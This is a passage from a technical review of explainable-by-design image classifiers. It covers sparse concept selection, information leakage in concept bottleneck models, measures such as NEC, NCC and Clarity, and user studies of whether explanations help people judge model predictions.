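- **The ℓ₀ gate** adds random noise during training, stretches the result a little beyond 0 and 1, and cuts off the excess. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, for example, a value of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which the cut turns into exactly 0.
- **The Bernoulli gate** treats σ(φ) as the probability that the concept is on and draws z at random during training.

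Each version has a penalty that favours sparse gates. After training, the developer sets a threshold, and only concepts above it count as active.

The selective model of Schrodi and colleagues uses a simpler rule. It takes its concepts from the activations of a trained classifier, by a method that splits them into recurring patterns, and scores each concept by how closely its direction matches that of the image's activations. A selector then subtracts a learned threshold from each score and discards the weak ones. Suppose three concepts score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and all have a threshold of 0.10. The researchers tried three selectors:

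| Selector | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Subtract the threshold and set negative results to zero | 0.20, 0.02, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Keep a score unchanged if it exceeds the threshold | 0.30, 0.12, 0 |
| Top-k, with k = 1 | Subtract the threshold and keep the k largest results | 0.20, 0, 0 |

They preferred top-k because the developer sets the number of concepts directly. On ImageNet, it kept 42 of 3,000 concepts per picture, or 1.4%. The model was 79.3% accurate, compared with 79.8% without the selector and 80.9% for the original black box. The share of concepts kept depends on the task. The bird model kept 64 of its 200 concepts, or 32%.

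A reader doesn't have to study all 42 concepts, because on average about five accounted for 95% of the weighted contributions to the predicted ImageNet class, compared with about nine without the selector. For birds, the selector reduced the number only from 5.8 to 5.3.

Schrodi and colleagues also asked ten people with a strong background in machine learning to compare the selective model's explanations with Label-free CBM's for 20 pictures each. They found the selective model's easier to understand in about 65% to 70% of the 200 ratings, and Label-free CBM's in about 15%. The preference was similar whether the models' predictions were right or wrong.

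This result is weak evidence about sparsity, because the researchers showed participants only the top five concepts from each model. The explanations differed in which concepts they listed. Label-free CBM often relied on things that weren't in the picture. For example, it classified a photograph of a broom by a lake as a flute, partly because of the concept "mellow, flute-like sound". The participants also judged which explanation was easier to understand, but the researchers didn't test whether they had understood it correctly.

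*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, selects concepts both for the task and for each input. Stammer and colleagues start with a large dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features and a black-box "teacher". They add one concept at a time:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts selected so far.
2. Find the images with the largest remaining error.
3. Locate the parts of those images that matter to the teacher but not to the current concept model.
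4. Among the features active in those parts, add the one that best accounts for the remaining error.

On a task with ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. Once the list is complete, the classifier trains on the first n concepts, with n varying at random, so it learns to classify from the first five or the first fifty. In use, it adds concepts in list order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on one picture of a gorilla and three on one of a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

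On average across six image datasets, the method selected 145 concepts and came within half a percentage point of the teacher's accuracy. Classifying skin lesions took many more concepts than classifying everyday objects. Stammer and colleagues point out that they choose concepts for agreement with the teacher, so the concept model will copy any shortcut the teacher relies on.

Some models vary the rules as well as the concepts from image to image. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) send each image to one of several small models, each with its own logical rules about concepts. Images that fit none of these models go to an opaque network. The researchers kept adding small models until these covered at least 90% of the images or the opaque network became too inaccurate on the rest. Predictions from the opaque network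 come without an explanation, but users can tell which ones they are.

### Asking the most informative question next

*AnyBottle* goes through its concepts in the same order for every picture. Information pursuit instead chooses each concept based on what it has already found, as a good player does in twenty questions. Geman and Jedynak introduced the method in 1996, and *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) combined it with deep networks.

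Suppose the answer is one of eight equally likely animals. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the answer to a yes/no question depends only on the animal, and a share p of the animals would give a "yes", the question yields

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If four of the eight animals have feathers, "Does it have feathers?" yields 1 bit of information. If only one has a trunk, "Does it have a trunk?" yields just 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably be no, which leaves seven candidates. Information pursuit therefore asks about feathers first. It then recalculates the value of every question for the four remaining animals, looks for one that splits them two and two, and identifies the animal after three questions. Guessing one animal at a time would take 4.4 questions on average.

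In general, the next question is the one with the largest mutual information with the answer, given all the replies so far:

next question = the q that maximises I(q(x); y | replies so far)

The program stops when one answer is probable enough, for example 99%, or when no remaining question would tell it much.

The calculation also accounts for unreliable answers. If a network detects feathers with a 10% error rate, the four-four question about feathers yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, slightly less than a perfectly reliable question about the trunk.

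A decision tree runs short of training records because each question divides them into smaller groups. Halving 6,000 bird photographs ten times would leave about six in each group, too few to choose an eleventh question well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a generative model, which learns how the replies and answers vary together, and use it to estimate the probabilities at each step. They build only the branch that the current picture follows, rather than the whole tree.

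For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow throat or upperparts. Four species remained likely. The sixth answer, about a black breast, ruled out two of them, and the seventh, about the colour of the back, ruled out the tropical kingbird. After nine questions, the program's confidence was 99%. On average, the program asked 14.7 of 312 possible questions.

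| Model | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree on the concepts | 68.8% |
| Information pursuit | 76.7% |
| Black box on the concepts | 76.3% |
| Black box on the photographs | 82.7% |

Limiting the classifier to a few questions barely reduced its performance here, since a black box with access to every concept did no better. The best black box scored six points higher because it used the photographs instead of the concepts.

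Explanations are not always this short. When the program classified news items by topic, it could ask only whether particular words appeared in the headline and short description. It needed 199 questions on average, because nearly all the answers were no. Like the older decision-tree programs, information pursuit is greedy, so it may miss the shortest series of questions.

### The part that stays opaque

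In all these image models, a neural network turns the pixels into concept scores. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained one to answer the questions about birds, and Koh and colleagues used large image networks for their first stage. De Santis and colleagues write that the final layer is interpretable but "the concept prediction remains a black-box". The second stage can be opaque too. In the X-ray models it was a small three-layer network, so the reader could see and change the ten concepts but could not see how the network combined them.

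To find out why a model reported "black wings", a user has to use post-hoc methods, which have the same problems here as on other networks. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied such methods to concept detectors and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The fault could lie in the detectors, in the saliency maps these methods produced, or in both. For instance, a detector might recognise the species first and then report its typical wing colour, which is one way unlabelled information can start to leak.

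A user can check the result for many concepts by looking at the bird, without knowing how the detector works. "Clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion are much harder to check. A dermatologist may be able to tell whether they are present, but the patient has to trust the network.

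## Do the concepts mean what their labels say, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The second stage of a concept bottleneck model receives only the concept scores, but a score can contain more information than its label describes. Suppose a model must distinguish two bird species that both have black wings, and its only concept is "black wings". The correct value is "yes" for every photograph, so a model that used only the presence of black wings would be right half the time. But if the first stage gives species A a score of 0.9 and species B a score of 0.6, the second stage can predict A whenever the score is above 0.75 and be right every time. Although a reader will take both scores to mean "present", the presence of black wings doesn't explain why the model predicted one species rather than the other.

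This is called leakage, because the score carries information that its label does not describe, and the model uses it to choose an answer. Leakage also means that correcting a score can make the answer wrong. A birdwatcher who sees that a bird of species B clearly has black wings, and raises the black-wings score from 0.6 to 1, will turn the model's right answer into a wrong one.

Joint training can reward this leakage. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.51 for 0.6. If every bird scores 0.9, the concept loss is 0.11 and the answer loss is ln 2 = 0.69, because the model can only guess between the two species. The total is 0.80 when λ = 1. If one species scores 0.9 and the other 0.6, the average concept loss rises to 0.31, but the answer loss can fall almost to zero, which can bring the total down to just over 0.31.

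Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal condition. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I is mutual information. If the two species are equally common, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about another concept, such as the shape of the beak.

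### How researchers found leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested the knee X-ray models with one of their ten concepts at a time. For comparison, the researchers trained a second stage on the true value of the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade.

| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
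| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With one concept, the joint model predicted the grade better than perfect knowledge of that concept would allow, and almost as well as with all ten. Its single concept score must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the grade itself.

Leakage can also occur when the first stage is trained without the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value was always "no". A second network then had to separate odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with each image's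 distance from the detector's boundary, so together they gave a rough position for every digit, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The true values of the two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when exactly one of them holds, the answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Either of its two concept scores alone predicted the missing condition fairly well. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, which arises when the concepts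 lack some of the information the answer requires.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared soft models, which pass on scores between 0 and 1, with hard models, which pass on only yes or no. On the bird photographs, they counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
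| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model identified the correct species in four out of five photographs, but it almost never got all 112 concepts right. This measure is strict, since a single wrong concept counts as a failure. Even so, the predicted concepts can't explain the model's accuracy on species.

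When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the soft joint models got worse. Corrections had helped Koh and colleagues' joint bird models. That may be because Koh and colleagues set the corrected values to typical training scores instead of 0 or 1.

### Random words as concepts

Models that score concepts with CLIP have no concept loss to keep each score tied to its label. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random words gave the same accuracy as the GPT-3 attributes. Their accuracy fell only slightly with 256 phrases but sharply with 64.

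A small example shows why. Suppose CLIP described an image with just two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless phrases happened to give these scores:

score 1 = 0.6a + 0.8b

score 2 = 0.8a − 0.6b

A classifier can recover a exactly by computing 0.6 × score 1 + 0.8 × score 2, and it can recover b in a similar way. The two scores therefore contain the same information as the image description, whereas a single phrase's score would lose some of it. CLIP's real description had 512 numbers, and Yan and colleagues suggest that 512 random phrases preserve nearly all of the information because they point in almost unrelated directions. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so a long list of them did worse than random words, although a short list did better.

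High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Yan and colleagues instead searched for a short list of useful attributes. Their model identified 60.3% of the birds with 32 attributes and 65.2% with 312.

### Counting the concepts that matter

If a long list of concepts can carry the whole image description, researchers have to compare models that use equally few concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposed the **number of effective concepts** (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. A developer adjusts the sparsity penalty when training the final layer until two models have the same NEC, then compares their accuracy.

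De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But one class may need many concepts to cover its variety, since a pineapple can be peeled on a plate or growing in a field, even if each photograph needs only a few. They therefore count concepts per decision. For one image and one class, the contribution of a concept is

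|concept score × weight|

The **number of contributing concepts** (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a chosen share of the total, averaged over all images and classes.

Suppose five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 10. The two largest add up to 9, so two concepts are enough for 90% coverage. Reaching 95% coverage, or 9.5, takes three. All five weights are non-zero, so NEC is five. At 100% coverage, the two measures agree unless a score is exactly zero.

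Both measures limit how many scores can leak information, but not how much each one leaks, so the X-ray model with a single concept would have passed either test easily.

### Accuracy at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues compared their Mechanistic CBM, which takes its concepts from a trained black box, with three earlier designs. The table gives accuracy when five concepts cover 95% of the contributions on average.

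| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, relabelled | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

With short explanations, the best concept model lost 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. With an NEC of 5, a stricter limit, the losses were 4.1, 10.0 and 4.9 points. A dermatologist might reasonably find the loss on skin lesions unacceptable, even if the smaller loss on birds might matter little to a birdwatcher. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, so its lower accuracy may come partly from using a different network rather than from its concepts.

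Allowing more concepts hides most of the differences in accuracy. On birds, Label-free CBM and the Mechanistic CBM are more than 15 points apart at a limit of five concepts, but they were close, at 71.1% and 74.2%, when De Santis and colleagues averaged the results over six limits from 5 to 30. Accuracy at the looser limits is also weak evidence that the concepts mean what their labels say. When De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure on birds with random names, real concepts clearly beat random ones only at three to five contributing concepts. From about ten upwards, both did about equally well.

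The table shows a relabelled VLG-CBM because the original leaks in another way. *VLG-CBM* reports large gains over earlier models, especially at a small NEC. It gets concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to mark them in the training images, but the detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. A concept that is positive only for goldfinches is almost the same as the class "goldfinch". De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with nonsense such as "bird pizza", and the model still came close to the black box's accuracy with an NCC of about 1.5. When they had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts. Doing this for ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

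### The Clarity study

Random words reveal leakage indirectly. Panousis and Marcos checked instead whether the concepts that a model uses for a photograph are true of it. They used two datasets in which people had labelled the attributes of every image: the birds, with 312 attributes, and a collection of scenes, with 102. Their measure, Clarity, combines three quantities:

- **Sparsity** is the share of concepts that are switched off for an image.
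- **Precision** is the share of switched-on concepts that the human labels confirm.
- **Accuracy** is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so the lowest value dominates it. A model with 0.84 sparsity, 0.15 precision and 0.83 accuracy has an ordinary average of 0.61 but a Clarity of 0.33. Panousis and Marcos chose this formula because they believe high accuracy cannot make up for false concepts.

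They computed concept scores in two ways, either from CLIP's similarity between image and phrase or from detectors trained on the human labels. They combined each with the ℓ₁, ℓ₀ and Bernoulli gates, which switch concepts on and off for each image, and also tested several published designs. These are some of the results for birds:

| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
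| CLIP scores, ℓ₀ gate | 83.2% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| CLIP scores, Bernoulli gate | 76.4% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Trained detectors, ℓ₀ gate | 80.0% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Trained detectors, Bernoulli gate | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The most accurate of these models used about 51 concepts per bird, of which roughly one in seven was correct. For a photograph of a cactus wren, it switched on 27 concepts, 2 of them correct, while the model with the highest Clarity switched on 12, 6 of them correct. On the scenes, the most accurate model again had the lowest precision, at 10%.

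When Panousis and Marcos left nearly every concept on, precision was about 11%, roughly what random choices would give, and the Post-hoc CBM did no better. CLIP's similarity scores also detected bird attributes poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. A model built on those scores still identified 83% of the birds, so the scores must have contained plenty of information about species that the labels did not describe.

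A more common measure, the percentage of individual yes/no concept decisions that are correct, would not have revealed this. One CLIP-based model scored 88% on that measure with a precision of 0.18. Since only about a tenth of the attributes apply to a typical bird, a model that answered "no" to everything would score about 90%.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the published designs, which their developers intended for much larger vocabularies. Precision may also be too strict, because it counts any active concept that is missing from the picture as an error. An open gate means that a concept's score counts towards the answer, and a concept's absence can be useful evidence. For example, the lack of black wings can be a good reason to reject a species.

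In the human study, 50 people recruited online each judged 30 cases, drawn from 100 bird photographs and eight models. They saw the active concepts, coloured green if they supported the model's answer and red if they opposed it. From these alone, they rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating its trust score and compared it with each measure:

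| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant. Models that used trained detectors had an average trust score of 0.79, while those that used CLIP scores averaged −0.03, which indicates neither trust nor distrust.

People evidently noticed when the concepts made little sense together. The study doesn't establish that Clarity is a better guide than precision alone, because the two correlations are nearly equal and come from eight models. The models also fall into two groups, trained detectors and CLIP scores, and the gap between the groups may produce most of the correlation. Panousis and Marcos report how confident people were in each model, but not how often their ratings matched the model's successes and mistakes, so the results don't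 show whether people's trust was well judged.

### Remedies and their costs

**Hard concepts** pass only a yes or no to the second stage, which removes the difference between predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. In the version by Havasi and colleagues, the second stage learns from true yes/no values. To classify a new image, the model draws many yes/no lists according to the predicted probabilities and averages the answers. Its accuracy on bird images was 79.5%, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model.

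Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the loss with an autoregressive model, which predicts each concept based on the earlier ones, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It took about five times as long to train as a soft model. It got every concept right for 81.4% of birds, but this result calls for some caution because the majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same labels, which a network could memorize.

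Hard concepts don't fully remove leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts can capture much of the structure of the digit images, because the pattern of answers narrows down where an image lies in the data. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping soft scores but computing them with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off.

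**Side channels.** If the named concepts are incomplete, a developer can add unnamed ones to carry the missing information openly. Havasi and colleagues gave a hard bird model 100 of these, and it matched the accuracy of a leaking soft model trained on the same incomplete set of named concepts. Corrections still worked, though less well when the model had only one or two groups of named concepts. The price is that part of each answer has no explanation. To show how large that part is, they calculate a completeness score:

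C = I(answer; concepts) / I(answer; concepts and image)

If C is 1, the named concepts contain everything in the image that helps predict the answer. The user can also switch the side channel off and accept lower accuracy. A side channel alone may not prevent leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to a soft, jointly trained model, the named scores still leaked.

**Better annotation.** Precision tripled in the Clarity study when detectors trained on human labels replaced CLIP scores under the Bernoulli gate, but such labels are expensive. GPT-4.1, which labels the images for the Mechanistic CBM, matched human labels on 69% of bird attributes when given 25 photographs at a time and on 74% when given one. The human labels are noisy, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in them. Labelling ImageNet one picture at a time would raise the cost from $370 to $9,250.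 Replacing GPT-4.1 with a weaker, open-source model lowered accuracy on ImageNet at five contributing concepts from 72.2% to 56.8%.

Using fewer concepts limits how much of the image description can pass through, and people can read a short list. It also lowers accuracy, as the results at five contributing concepts show, and a few very informative scores can still leak information.

### Is a leaking explanation still faithful?

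The explanation "species A, because of its black wings" combines the claim that the "black wings" score drives the answer with the claim that the label describes that score. Leakage affects these two claims very differently.

In a model with a linear final layer, the score is guaranteed to affect the answer. If the weight is 10, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the total by exactly 3, whatever the score means. Saliency maps don't have that guarantee. But a neural network produces the score, and the model's design doesn't guarantee that the label describes it. If the label is wrong, the explanation is faithful only as a list of numbers, much like a sparse linear model that runs on unnamed embeddings. In the comparison by De Santis and colleagues, one DN-CBM correctly identified a melanoma from two concepts whose labels, "magnesium" and "ted", explain nothing about the skin.

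*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to these two properties in a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on CLIP. Kulkarni and colleagues scored how well a name matched each feature, and how reliably forcing the feature on made a connected language model produce that name. Only 19% of features were above average on both scores, and about 17% would be if the scores were unrelated. This is a warning to anyone who builds a concept model from such features, because how well a name matches a feature barely predicts whether the feature has the named effect. The autoencoder also had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists drawn up for ImageNet, the dataset the autoencoder was trained on.

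Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and that banning it makes concept models useless in practice. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model limited to a list of animal concepts without "scales" could not reliably recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting the extra information through but keeping it separate from the part of each score that a correction changes. To encourage this separation, training penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values.

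The main test used bird models with only 22 named concepts. A version designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A version with 500 additional unnamed scores and the new penalty identified 73.3%, predicted the named concepts about equally well, and benefited more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two non-leaking models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

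These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are less convincing on explanation. The five largest weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones, on unnamed scores, determine which of several similar species the model predicts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaking model with the same 22 concepts would explain no more and be wrong more often. That is fair if users know the explanation is partial. Given the difference in accuracy, the two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, and on many of those the named concepts alone would probably have led to a different species. A user who reads only the five concepts with the largest weights can't tell which photographs those are.

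## Do people understand and decide better with explainable-by-design models?

A faithful explanation with accurate labels may still be no use to the person reading it. Experiments with people measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Simulation:** predicting what the model will output for a given input.
- **Error detection:** noticing when the model is wrong.
- **Appropriate reliance:** following the model when it does better than the person would, and ignoring it when it does worse.
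- **Decision quality:** making better decisions with the model than without it.

A loan officer who knows the lender's three-term formula can simulate the model perfectly by working out any applicant's score. The officer might still overlook a missed payment that a clerk entered twice, or trust the score too much because the formula is easy to follow.

### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

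Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version was

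price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

On nearly every apartment the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who were given a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

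Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. Participants with a model made smaller errors than those without one, but the model alone made the smallest errors, so participants would have done better by following it more closely.

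The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model could not handle. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are. This fault is visible to anyone who looks for it in the formula, yet people who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. The other apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Here too, people who saw the formula ended up further from the true price than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did best.

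The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

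Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed the unusual apartment. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, though none of them measured attention directly. The researchers suggest some easy remedies, such as asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

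These experiments undermine the assumption that people will catch a model's mistakes once they can see how it works. But they compared giving people a formula with giving them no explanation, so they don't show that a post-hoc explanation would have done better. A list of SHAP scores might have been just as distracting.

### How much complexity people can handle

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule recommended dairy or vegetables in certain weather and moods. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation fit the rules, or say whether the result of that check would change if the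 alien's situation changed.

The researchers varied how long the rules were, how often the same conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
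| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Only new concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination in full than when the rules named it and defined it separately.

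The gap between concepts and lines comes partly from the study's design. Every question required all the new concepts, whereas a reader could skip a line that didn't apply. The concepts were also unfamiliar. "Black wings" needs no definition, so it probably takes a reader less than six seconds, but "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" is about as unfamiliar to a patient as the new concepts were to the participants.

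More complex rules did not clearly cause more mistakes, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed situation than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome is asking that kind of question. The rules may also be harder to use than these results suggest, because the analysis included only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions.

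In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the number of concepts in an explanation. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface used these to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

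| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Model's answer identified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants would identify the model's answer 25% of the time by guessing, so all the explanations helped. But concepts had little advantage over examples, even though participants didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves, and people took much longer with 32 concepts than with 8 but did no better. The concept explanations came from a linear model fitted afterwards to a network's outputs. Many concept bottleneck models have a final layer of the same form, so people reading one would face a similar task.

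Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked participants how many concepts they would choose, after showing them that longer explanations matched the model more often. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. The selective ImageNet model exceeds this limit with 42 concepts per picture, though only a few of them matter much.

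These results give only loose support to Rudin's limit of seven items, plus or minus two. The figure comes from a 1956 article on working memory by the psychologist George Miller. Rudin also cites a 2010 article by Nelson Cowan whose title puts the number at four. Both articles concern what people can hold in mind, but someone using a written rule list can reread it. What counts as one item also depends on the reader. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are three items to a reader who recognises the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA, and nine to one who doesn't.

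Neither experiment found a limit near seven. Lage and colleagues fitted straight lines to their response times, so their analysis could not have revealed a sudden jump. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 60% of people chose more than nine concepts, the top of Rudin's range, but people missed over a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight. Shorter explanations are easier to use, but people will accept more concepts than they can reliably check.

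### Saliency maps against explainable image models

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, who ran 19 small studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers. They tested one post-hoc method, GradCAM, and three image classifiers that are explainable by design:

- **BagNet** scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence for each class.
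- **ProtoPNet** compares parts of the image with prototypes, patches of training images that it has learned to treat as typical of a class.
- **ProtoTree** arranges prototypes in a decision tree and asks at each step whether the image contains the one shown.

In one task, people saw a prediction about a bird with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to use the explanations. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

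| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct species from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones with BagNet and ProtoPNet, where they believed the correct ones 18 to 20 percentage points more often, compared with 5 points for GradCAM. On photographs of everyday objects, however, the gap was 16 points for GradCAM and 2 for BagNet. GradCAM was also clearly the best at helping people pick the correct species, but when the model was wrong, people using it picked the correct one only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

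People often could not identify BagNet's prediction from its explanations, even though the explanations are faithful. BagNet always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so a reader only has to find the reddest of four maps. People identified the predicted class 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart.

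The problem with the prototype models was instead that their similarity scores did not match people's ratings of what looks alike. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06. Participants did understand decision trees, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. They could follow the steps but had no good way to judge whether each was right.

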